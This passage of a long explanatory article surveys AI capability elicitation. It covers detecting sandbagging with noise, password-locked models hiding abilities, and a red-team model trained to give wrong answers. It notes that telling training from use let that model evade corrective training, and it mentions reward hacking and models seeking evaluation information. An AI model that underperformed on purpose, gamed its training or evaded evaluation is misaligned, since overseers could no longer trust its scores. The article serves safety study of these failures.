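Taylor and colleagues tried a version of it after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Noise typically doubled the scores of models that had only been told to underperform. The effect was much weaker for Cedar and Oak. The ratio of the score with noise to the score without it averaged 1.09 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but the results overlapped too much for a tester to judge a single model by its ratio. Cedar's ratio reached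 1.25 on two tests, but its score often rose with noise even when it had its password.

Chance alone can push the ratio above one, because the tester picks the best of several runs. Suppose a model that is hiding nothing has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Its score will typically vary by about five percentage points from run to run. The best of ten runs will average about 58%, which is about 1.15 times its usual 50%. Repeating each run many times reduces the problem, but this takes a lot of computation when every run is a long task with tools.

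The method has worked better elsewhere. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that noise could detect some models they had trained to resist reward-based elicitation. It seems to work best when the underperformance is fragile, so a rise in the score is a reason to investigate, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model is doing its best.

### Training with weak supervision

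The training that exposed Cedar needed a correct solution. For a task that the testers can't do themselves, such as judging a new research idea, they may have nobody who can write one. Ryd and colleagues (2026) studied whether weaker models could provide the training instead, in an experiment described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb...*

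A red team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to give plausible but wrong answers to olympiad mathematics, science and programming problems when instructed to in its system prompt. The model did so up to 90% of the time. A blue team tried to restore the model's performance using ten answers known to be correct and either a weak supervisor, GPT-4o-mini, or a very weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could prepare the model to withstand them.

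| Training method | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Example answers from the weak supervisor | 85–94% |
| Example answers from the very weak supervisor, mathematics | 40% |
| Ten verified answers as examples | 83–99% |
| Reward alone | Little or none in almost every run |
| A supervisor's example answers, then reward | 88–99% |

Reward alone failed for two reasons. When a supervisor judged the answers, it often couldn't tell a convincing mistake from a correct solution, so training reinforced whatever persuaded the supervisor. The reward rose while accuracy stayed the same. This is called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. With the ten verified answers, the reward was accurate, but the model kept getting those problems wrong, so training had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

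A weak supervisor's example answers are often wrong, but they are real attempts at the problem, and training the model to imitate them disrupted its habit of answering badly on purpose. The model then produced some correct answers, which reward could reinforce. Combining imitation with reward helped most in mathematics with the very weak supervisor, where it raised recovery from 40% to 88%. Where the blue team had better examples, imitation alone recovered most of the performance.

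These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. In another experiment, the red team gave the model cues that distinguished the two. It could then answer correctly during training, which left little for the training to correct, and return to wrong answers afterwards. With the very weak supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, the reward stage partly reversed the gains from the examples. Evaluation awareness can therefore undermine the corrective training as well as the test, so a developer would have to make the prompts, settings and surrounding information the same in training as in use.

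The tasks in this experiment were short and took a single step. In a long research project, a model could read the wrong data file or introduce a small logical error, and a supervisor would have much more trouble telling sabotage from an honest mistake. As with the password locks, the planted behaviour may also have been unusually easy to undo.

### Simpler causes of a low score

In all of these experiments, someone told the model to underperform, trained it to, or gave it a reason to. The results are good evidence that a model can sandbag, but weak evidence that current models do so when no one has set them up to. No one has caught a model sandbagging in ordinary use, but that isn't very reassuring, given that the blue team in the auditing game cleared Cedar after 160 hours of work. Anyone who claims that a particular model sandbagged still has to rule out more ordinary explanations.

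Refusal is one innocent cause of low scores. If safety training makes a model decline questions about weapons, it will score low on a weapons test without trying to mislead the tester. Format errors are another cause. Oak often underperformed on hacking tasks because it failed to use its tools properly, and the blue team could not rule out an innocent explanation because the trusted Llama model made similar errors. A model may also work too little on a problem because the prompt or token budget doesn't call for more. The benign models that improved after irrelevant prompts had not been hiding anything.

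Even a model that works out the right answer and then gives a wrong one may not be sandbagging. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic on "answer thrashing", in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes concluded during training that one answer to a mathematics or science question was correct and then decided to give another. Anthropic describes this as conflicted reasoning, in loops that seemed confused or distressed. A wrong answer to a training question would normally reduce the model's reward, so the mistake had no obvious purpose.

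Good results on other tests don't rule out sandbagging. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than expected in two conditions of SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task. In a blog post, thezvi cites the model's high scores in other settings as a reason to think it was almost certainly not sandbagging, but remains suspicious of the drop. High scores elsewhere are evidence against broad underperformance like Cedar's, but much weaker evidence against narrow underperformance like that of Oak, which hid its ability on only one of the tests.

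False alarms are a bigger problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that ten of 1,000 models sandbag, and that a detector catches nine of them but also flags a tenth of the other 990. Only nine of the 108 models it flags will be sandbagging. Testers should therefore follow an alarm with further elicitation before concluding that the model has deceived them.

Training generally rewards models for getting answers right, which pushes them towards high scores. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. Business Standard reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's models had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get information about it. A model that pursues a high score in one setting could still sandbag, or deliberately score low, in another where the consequences are different.

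Jang and colleagues looked for early signs of this in current leading models. When the models had enough information about their training, they sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back, more often if they had picked up that information from their surroundings instead of the system prompt. They mostly lacked a tendency to act on this reasoning.

Testers could use better controls to tell whether a model is responding to the consequences of its score or to the wording of the prompt. Suppose a model scores 80% normally and 60% when told that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. The tester could repeat the test, first telling the model instead that a score above 50% will end the session early, and then that it will lead to deployment. If the score falls to 60% each time, the extra sentence is probably distracting the model or acting as a hint to aim low. If it falls only when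 success would prevent deployment, sandbagging becomes a much better explanation, though the prompt would still have supplied the motive.

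## When does a model count as possessing an ability?

The claim that a model is sandbagging implies that it has an ability it isn't showing. So does the claim that it refuses to do something it could do, or that a better prompt would have brought out more. Philosophers have long tried to explain what it means for a person to have an unused ability, and several machine learning papers have offered shorter definitions for models. These accounts mostly agree about password-locked models but disagree about models that succeed only once in 1,000 tries, only with special software, or only after a lot of training.

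### Abilities in people

A trained tennis player with no racket or court nearby still knows how to serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls this a general ability. At the service line with a racket and ball, she would also have the specific ability to serve. A password-locked model is like the player without a racket when its user doesn't know the password. A test score measures what a model can do under the test's conditions, while a claim about a latent capability is usually about a general ability.

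The best-known account of ability is the conditional analysis:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

This explains how someone who is sitting still can have the ability to walk. But trying and failing doesn't always show that an ability is missing. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses is still able to make such putts. A defender of this view can reply that she lacked only the specific ability to make that putt on that occasion.

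The philosopher Keith Lehrer found a more serious problem in 1968. He imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets but having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they reminded him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but the aversion prevents him from choosing to. The conditional is therefore true even though he is unable to take a sweet. A model would raise the same problem if it were trained to refuse so thoroughly that no input could get it to attempt a task.

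Christopher Peacocke's repair, described in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, adds that trying must be a close possibility. In the entry's counterexample, the aversion is a passing mood, so trying is a close possibility, but the person still can't take a sweet while the mood lasts. Similarly, a model might refuse only while its system prompt contains a certain sentence. Trying is then a close possibility for the model, but a user who can't delete the sentence may still get nothing from it.

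Simple conditionals also fail for objects. A crystal glass is fragile, which seems to mean that it would break if someone struck it. C. B. Martin described cases, now known as *finks*, in which the trigger would remove the property, such as a glass that would turn to steel just before the blow. Mark Johnston described *masks*, which leave the property in place but block its effect, as packing material does inside a glass. A filter that blocks a model's dangerous answers is a mask. An open-weight model built so that any attempt to fine-tune it destroyed the ability would be a fink. The simple conditional analysis of dispositions still has defenders, but *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that two of their defenses fail.

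Some philosophers respond by defining abilities through dispositions. Michael Fara holds that a person can do something in given circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries in those circumstances. On this view, a mask hides an ability without removing it. Critics object that people who face an obstacle they can't control are, in an ordinary sense, unable to act. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, also argue that this approach has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* argues that it is inadequate for reasons unrelated to free will, the subject that motivated much of the work.

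### Possibility and luck

The modal analysis drops the reference to trying. It holds that someone can do A if she does A in some possible situation that meets a certain condition. Anthony Kenny raised two objections in 1975. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime, so hitting it is possible for him, but he doesn't have the ability to hit it. His other objection concerns a rule that possibility obeys:

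◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B).

If A or B is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. Someone drawing from a face-down pack can pick a card that is red or black. If ability followed the same rule, she would be able to pick a red card on request or a black card on request, but she can do neither.

A model that guesses on true-or-false questions is in the same position. Each of its answers is right or wrong, but it can't reliably give either kind on request. Scores far below chance therefore revealed that some of the locked models still had the ability being tested.

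One reply to Kenny is to require success across a range of similar situations. Romy Jaster, for example, holds that someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to act. Benchmarks work in a similar way. Barbara Vetter instead treats abilities as a kind of potentiality, which a thing can have without any particular trigger. But she accepts that potentialities obey the rule above, so she needs another explanation for why abilities do not.

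Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues revised the conditional analysis in 2017. On their account, a person can do A if some action is "practically available" to her and she would do A if she tried that action. This can handle Lehrer's case if taking a sweet is not practically available to the person in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they don't explain what makes an action available, which leaves much of the original question open. David Lewis had sketched a similar account, on which a person can do something if no obstacle prevents a basic action that would amount to doing it, but this account needs a theory of obstacles.

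### The conditional analysis applied to models

Harding and Sharadin give the fullest account for machine learning in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They do not assume that models are agents. They think ideas about human ability can also help explain the abilities of things that are not agents, since people already say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture.

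On one view, a language model consists of its parameters and architecture, which determine a score for every possible next token. The prompt, sampling method, content filters and other software are *background conditions*. The boundary is a convention on this view, so it would make sense to count software as part of the model if it stayed the same in every evaluation. Software that chained many calls together in a complex way would create a new model.

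On their definition, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed at the task when the best explanation of those outputs is that they were directed at it. They call this "trying", without claiming that models have intentions.

They also propose a practical test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when "plus" replaces the symbol. A model told to answer 57 to everything would also get 23 + 34 right, but it would still answer 57 when asked for 24 + 34, which shows that it wasn't trying to add.

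This test can also show when a prompt gives the answer away. Suppose the prompt contains a French–English dictionary, and the tester changes the entry for *chien* to "cat". A model that only looks words up will translate *chien* as "cat". The result isn't decisive, because a model that can translate French without the dictionary might still follow it.

The test has a weakness that matters for sandbagging. If a model always gives the correct sum plus one, its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so they count as attempts to add, and every attempt fails. The better explanation is that the model adds correctly and then spoils the answer. Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers can't always tell from behaviour alone which explanation is best, and may need to examine the computation inside the model.

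To measure an ability, they would discard the outputs that were not attempts and see how often the rest succeed. If only attempts can succeed, the two parts combine as

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Suppose one model attempts a problem in 0.2% of samples and solves it in half of those attempts. Another always attempts it and succeeds 0.1% of the time. Both succeed once in 1,000 samples on average, but the first model's low rate is mostly due to refusals. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction between attempting and succeeding to explain how safety training can make harmful answers rarer by lowering the chance of an attempt, without removing the ability to produce them. Solved examples in a prompt can raise that chance by showing the model which task to attempt, while step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

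Discarding outputs can leave very little evidence. If a model attempts only two of 1,000 questions and gets both right, those two successes are a poor basis for a claim about all 1,000. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

### Reliable success for the right reason

Harding and Sharadin require reliability partly to exclude lucky successes. They imagine a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any text, including a correct proof, but it has almost no abilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 100-token answer is about one in 10⁴⁷⁰.

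Reliable success can still be a coincidence. In one example, Kevin seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might have memorised the test vases' labels, or he might be picking out the ones in poor condition, which happen to be the forgeries. Models do similar things. Researchers found that BERT, a language model from 2018, did well on a test of logical inference largely by using simple shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

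Whether a shortcut matters depends on where someone uses the model. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who only ever showed him vases he had already seen, he would do the job well. Harding and Sharadin would say he has an ability specific to that setting but lacks the general ability to detect forgeries. A model that has memorised its test questions is likewise useful to someone who asks only those questions.

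A model's failure at a task can be as misleading as its success, because the model may still have the ability. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which also depends on circumstances. Poor lighting may stop an expert from spotting a forgery, but it doesn't remove their expertise. Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to models whose scores change with the prompt.

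They also draw on the psychologist Chaz Firestone to argue that the same conditions may hold some models back more than others. Giving every model an identical prompt is therefore not necessarily fair, and each should be tested under the conditions in which it does best. The same applies to comparing models with people. But the distinction between competence and performance can't settle what counts as part of the ability being tested. In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses, for example, it can't settle whether memory is part of that ability.

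### Working definitions

Machine learning researchers have usually wanted a definition of ability for a particular purpose. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, defines capability in order to distinguish inability from misalignment. It counts a model as capable of a task if the model can be made to do it by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, by changing the network directly, or by any other technique that draws on latent capabilities without adding new ones.

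Researchers gave Codex programming problems preceded by three examples of either correct or subtly faulty code. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex was capable of better code than it produced. They thought it unlikely that strange input had temporarily taken the ability away, since Codex had trained on plenty of poor code and the bugs were common ones.

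The appendix gives another sufficient condition. If a model can do task Y, and Y requires X, then the model can do X. By this rule, the model that always gives the sum plus one would count as able to add. But it is hard to show that Y requires X. Playing legal chess seems to require tracking the board, but a model might use some other method, or track the board internally without being able to describe it. A claim based on this rule therefore needs evidence about how the model does the task.

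Greenblatt and colleagues' definition requires success under some "reasonable" prompt. They intended it to cover abilities that someone could exploit by prompting a model, or that a misaligned model could use. Similarly, *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A model that needed fine-tuning on a single demonstration would seem to lack the ability under this definition, but have it under the one in the Codex paper.

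Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* avoids the question of possession by defining a capability as an upper bound, produced by an evaluation, on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many hidden flaws the model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators choose a measure, build a similar task, elicit the best performance they can and extrapolate to the real setting.

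This definition is useful for deciding what safeguards a deployment needs, but it is an odd way to define ability. A careless evaluator who reports the highest possible score has given a valid upper bound for any model, even one that can do nothing. The bound also changes with the deployment, even if the model stays the same.

### Five cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on the same cases. Besides a password-locked model, the table covers four others:

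- A refusing model declines a request but gives good answers after a jailbreak.
- A third model makes a real attempt every time and succeeds once in 1,000 samples.
- A fourth fails in an ordinary setup but succeeds reliably with a special harness.
- A fifth fails under every prompt and harness but succeeds after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples.

The entries apply each account as its definition reads, since most of the sources do not discuss all five cases.

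| Account | Password-locked | Refusing | One success in 1,000 | Special harness only | After 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | Yes, if its weak answers are not attempts | Yes | No | Only with the harness | No |
| Modal analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes, if one success is enough | Yes, if the harness is allowed | No, if the parameters must stay fixed |
| Fara's dispositions | Yes, but masked | Yes, but masked | No | Depends on whether the ordinary setup is a mask | No |
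| Mandelkern and colleagues | Yes, with the password | Yes, if an attempt is available | No | Yes, with the harness | No |
| Harding and Sharadin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, or a new model has it | No, a new model has it |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the harness adds no ability | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Not covered | No |
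| Redwood Research | Counts if the password could turn up in use | Counts if users can jailbreak it | Counts towards the risk | Counts if users can get the harness | Counts if users can do the training |

The accounts agree most about the password-locked model because the password contains no help with the task, but they differ on when the model counts as having the ability for a user who doesn't know the password. Redwood Research's definition depends on who could find the password, while the others mostly depend on whether a suitable input exists.

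Jailbreaks do the same for the refusing model, but suppose that no prompt worked and that brief fine-tuning did. The model would then lack the ability under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition but have it under the Codex definition. Harding and Sharadin's remarks support both answers. They think that flawless refusal training would intuitively have removed the ability, and they suggest borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' condition to get this result. They measure how available an action is to a language model by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. But they also treat success after very little fine-tuning as evidence that the original model already had the ability.

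The conflict disappears if one specifies what access a person has to the model. A model that always refuses a task can't do it for someone who can only send prompts, but someone who has its parameters might be able to remove the refusal in an afternoon.

The model that succeeds once in 1,000 samples must have much of what the task needs if it is not just guessing, as when the answer is a long working program. But it lacks the reliability that most of the accounts require. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* covers such cases with two thresholds. Success is practically impossible below the lower one, and the model has a stable ability above the higher one. Problems in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning.

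If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts, a user who can check answers may not care about the low success rate, because 1,000 independent samples give a 63% chance of at least one success. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. They also accept that how reliable a model must be depends on the ability, since a single success may be a concern for some harmful outputs. It is reasonable to say that this model can't do the task reliably, but that a patient user with a good checker can often get it done.

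Whether a model that needs a harness has the ability itself depends largely on what the harness does. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability *narrow* if it depends only on someone's internal constitution, and *wide* if it also depends on their surroundings. Unless the test was meant to measure memory, a harness that only keeps the model's earlier reasoning lets the model use an ability it already has, as better lighting does for Kevin. A harness that searches for solutions is more like a second expert, and the resulting ability belongs to the model and the software together. Many real harnesses do some of both, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

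### Ability and the ability to learn

On most of the accounts, the fifth model did not have the ability before its training, just as a child who could learn French in three years can't speak it now. Nearly any capable model could learn many tasks from 100,000 examples. If that counted as having the ability, the word "latent" would no longer distinguish models that need only a hint from those that need extensive training.

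The Codex appendix doesn't draw this distinction well, because it compares the amount of training data with the amount used in pretraining. If each of the 100,000 examples is 500 tokens long, they come to 50 million tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used almost 120,000 times as many. By that standard, 50 million tokens is tiny, but it's enough text for hundreds of books. The rest of the appendix's definition seems meant to exclude training that adds new capabilities, but the size of a dataset can't show whether training on it added any.

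Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters, so fine-tuning produces a different model, whose success doesn't automatically count as the original's. This criterion is clear, but it doesn't match the difference between revealing an ability and teaching one. A dictionary in the prompt supplies vocabulary without changing any parameters, while fine-tuning on one demonstration can change many parameters and teach almost nothing about the task. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by treating light fine-tuning as evidence about the original model.

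A more informative test is to compare how quickly the model and a control learn the task, as Jain and colleagues did with their story-writing models. A model may have only some of the component skills, which gives it a head start in learning the task, and the size of that head start is more informative to report than a yes or no.

### Attaching an intervention and a cost

The accounts disagree largely because they allow testers to change different things. One way to deal with this is to include the change in the claim. A tester would then report the model's score on a task, the intervention used to reach it, and the resources that intervention required, rather than only that the model can do the task.

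The philosopher Kittle similarly argues that an ability is defined by a set of triggering conditions, a result and a set of circumstances, so changing the circumstances can pick out a different ability. The linguist Angelika Kratzer treats "can" as relative to facts that the context supplies. If someone steals Jane's bicycle, it is true both that she can ride a bicycle, given her skills, and that she can't, given that she no longer has one.

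*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) gives a formal version for models that process images as well as text. It defines a model's capability on a task X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)),

where X = 1 means success, A is the state of the other tasks that X depends on, and "do" means that the tester sets that state. Suppose a model has to compare two bars in a chart, which requires reading their heights. In an invented example, it succeeds 40% of the time unaided, 90% when the tester supplies the correct heights, and 15% when the tester supplies false ones. The paper would call these its natural, intrinsic and resilience capabilities. The 90% suggests that the model compares numbers well but reads charts badly. Even the "intrinsic" figure depends on which prerequisites the tester listed, so it doesn't reveal an ability independent of the test.

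Naming the intervention in a claim about a model's ability makes the disagreements in the table easier to understand. The fifth model scores badly with prompts alone and well after 100,000 examples, and everyone can accept both results. Naming the intervention also makes the claim more useful to a developer, who can ask which interventions the expected users could carry out.

The resources needed to bring out an ability are harder to reduce to one number. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing power needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard an ability is to bring out. But computing power, like EDL, leaves out the work of finding the right intervention. A useful report would give at least the access, information and computation that the intervention needed, and the effort of finding it. Often there will be no single ranking of methods, because one may need more computing power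 and another rarer expertise, and which is easier depends on who is trying.

A measure of the effort needed to elicit an ability must also count what the intervention contributes. A prompt that contains a finished program and asks the model to repeat it is easy to run and works every time. Without a condition like Greenblatt and colleagues' requirement that the prompt be "reasonable", this approach would credit almost every model with the ability to write almost any program that fits in its prompt.

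The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a deeper worry about accounts like Kratzer's: whether someone has an ability shouldn't depend on the speaker's interests. This worry is manageable for models, because people's interests decide which intervention they ask about but not how the model scores after it. If a tiny intervention works on one model and fails on another, the difference must come from the models themselves, and "latent ability" is a reasonable name for it.

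### Can anyone refute a claim about latent ability?

A sceptic might object that nothing could ever count against the claim that a model has an ability, because even if 10,000 prompts fail, the next one might still work. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition has this problem. So does Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure, under which a model lacks an ability only if no background conditions produce reliable success. The number of possible prompts is finite for a model that accepts a limited length of text, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens.

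The objection holds for the unrestricted claim that some prompt would bring out an ability. Although one success would prove the claim, no practical number of failures can disprove it. The claim is still meaningful. The claim that a certain species survives somewhere in the deep ocean has the same structure, and it is either true or false. But failing to rule out a hidden ability is not evidence that a model has one.

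A claim that a model has a latent ability is easier to refute if it names the intervention that would reveal the ability. For example, a single test could refute the claim that "this model will reach 60% on these problems after fine-tuning on four correct demonstrations." A failure would still leave open whether some other intervention would work.

If researchers interpret a result only after seeing it, they can attribute any improvement from training to an ability the model already had, and any lack of improvement to weak training. The experiment then provides no evidence about whether the model had the ability. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance what would count as revealing the ability, such as the model learning at least ten times faster than a control. Harding and Sharadin make a similar recommendation for their test of trying, which they want evaluators to register before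 seeing the results.

Password-locked models show that a model can have an ability it doesn't display, because they display the ability when given the password. For an ordinary model, a claim about hidden abilities has to rest on indirect evidence, such as its training, how quickly it learns, and what similar models can do.

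## What can a failed test prove about an ability that might be brought out later?

Developers sometimes defend releasing a model with an argument from inability, which holds that testers tried hard to make the model do something harmful and couldn't, so users won't be able to either. Failed tests can't rule out that some untried prompt would work, but the developer only needs to show that nobody with access to the model is likely to bring the ability out. Failed tests can support that conclusion if several other things are true.

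### What the argument assumes

Testers can't observe a model's future users, so they use a red team as a stand-in. Redwood Research calls this *human-bounding* elicitation because it puts an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or adding software. Testers also can't observe how the model will behave once it is in use, so they prepare a version that should behave at least as dangerously. This is *generalization-bounding* elicitation, which puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour. Both arguments work only if the stand-in is at least as dangerous as what it replaces.

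| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The harmful task requires what the model failed to do | Users find a route that avoids the difficult step |
| The testers brought out at least as much ability as any user will | A user has better data, better software or more time |
| The model did at least as well in the test as it would in use | The model sandbags, or has an aversion that the testers didn't remove |
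| The testers made enough attempts to see a rare success | Users make many more attempts than the testers did |
| Nothing important changes after the test | Someone publishes a better elicitation method |

To check whether a red team can stand in for malicious users, a developer mostly has to compare the two groups' skills and resources. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and its members are probably more skilled, so the terrorists are likely to fail where the contractors failed. The same team would be a poor stand-in for a government with its own AI researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a team's skill with one model may not carry over to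 the next.

The model's own behaviour is harder to bound. Developers often test a helpful-only version, but Redwood Research lists several reasons why it might still underperform, such as a remaining aversion to dangerous tasks or a tendency to imitate people. If testers ask an imitative model to fool a detector that reads its activations, it may write what a person would say in reply instead of working out how to do it. Helpful-only training will probably remove an aversion that appears on many tasks, because the aversion will show up during training, but it is less likely to remove one that appears only on the tasks in the final test.

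Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself is a stronger method, but it needs training examples that expose the problem. Suppose a model holds back on only one of ten dangerous tasks, and a developer trains it on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. There is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set, in which case training never corrects the fault directly.

Training on human demonstrations can also hold back a model that works best in ways people don't. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so an agent that learned to imitate people might do worse.

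### What 300 failures rule out

Even a perfect stand-in can fail by chance. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of failing n times in a row is again (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that the failures leave open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on a model's success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, testers would still see 300 straight failures about 5% of the time, but a user who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

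| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | Over 99.99% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

To be 95% confident that users have at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, testers need about 58 failures for every attempt users will make. If a single success is enough to cause the harm, it doesn't matter whether one person makes 1,000 attempts or 1,000 people make one each.

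The success rate may be well below the limit, and may well be zero. The limit also accounts only for bad luck in sampling. If every attempt used the same unsuitable prompt, another 300 failures would only confirm that the prompt doesn't work. A password-locked model, for example, could fail any number of times without its password and still succeed with it.

If testers instead try 300 different tasks once each, the 1% limit applies to the average success rate on tasks of that kind. If the model always solves one task in 200 and never solves the rest, a random selection of 300 has a 22% chance of including none that it can solve. A user who needed a task the model can solve would still succeed on the first attempt.

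How many attempts a user can make depends on the task. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an OpenAI model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker using private computers to search public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside another organisation's network probably couldn't.

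Testers can learn more from a long task if they measure its parts. Suppose a harmful task has ten steps, and the model completes each independently with probability 0.4. It completes the whole task about once in 9,500 attempts (0.4¹⁰), so 300 full attempts would probably all fail. But 100 attempts at each step would give a rough estimate of every step's success rate, and multiplying these gives an estimate for the whole task. Testers could also calculate how a later improvement in the steps would change that estimate. At 0.6 per step, the model would complete the whole task about once in 165 attempts.

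### Gains without retraining

Past improvements can help estimate how much a model might improve after its test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods for improving a model after its original training. To compare gains across benchmarks, they calculated a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the method, and would have needed C′ to reach it without the method, the gain is C′/C.

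| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | The same |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing the one that a trained checker rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
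| Adding software that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully prepared scientific papers | About 5 in science and over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | The same |

Most of the methods gave gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people could therefore afford to improve a model that they could never afford to train.

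The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a new method may choose benchmarks on which it does well. A gain can also be large because extra training computation hardly helps on that benchmark. One of their extrapolations was 1.2 million, and they say that some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

A developer doesn't need a margin for gains that the test already includes, and tests now ordinarily include step-by-step reasoning and tools. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining methods brings diminishing returns. But the 2026 results on memory features and token budgets show that such tests can leave much of a model's ability unused. The score increases in those results don't convert directly into compute-equivalent gains.

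A developer who knows how a test score rises with training computation can convert an expected gain in ability into a safety margin on the score. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation adds 15 percentage points. A gain equivalent to a fivefold increase in computation then adds 15 × log₁₀ 5, or about 10 points, and one equivalent to a twentyfold increase adds about 20. If a score of 50% would be dangerous, a developer who expects gains equivalent to as much as a twentyfold increase should start to worry at about 30%.

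### Forecasting abilities in larger models

Fine-tuning can also help to predict what larger models will do. On some tasks, language models score no better than chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, after which their scores climb. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict this value using only models that were still at chance. They described the score as

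score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which improvement begins, A sets how steeply the score then rises, and B is the score before that point.

They fine-tuned versions of OpenLLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at various stages of pretraining. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss than prompted ones, meaning that weaker models could already do the task. More fine-tuning examples moved the starting point further towards weak models. The researchers fitted this shift with

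E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C come from the data. They then set D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for models that nobody had fine-tuned on the task.

On all four benchmarks tested, the predicted value was within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) of the true one. In some cases, the prediction required only models trained with a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared. However, larger models could already do all four tasks, so these were tests on known cases. The method also needs suitable training examples and at least some models that improve after fine-tuning.

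This helps a developer interpret a failed test. If a prompted model scores at chance but fine-tuning on a few hundred examples brings it above chance, the next, larger model may not need fine-tuning. The warning may come late, because a fourfold increase in computation is less than most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues found. A better elicitation method could therefore bring out the ability in the current model before anyone trains the larger one.

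### Models that nobody can recall

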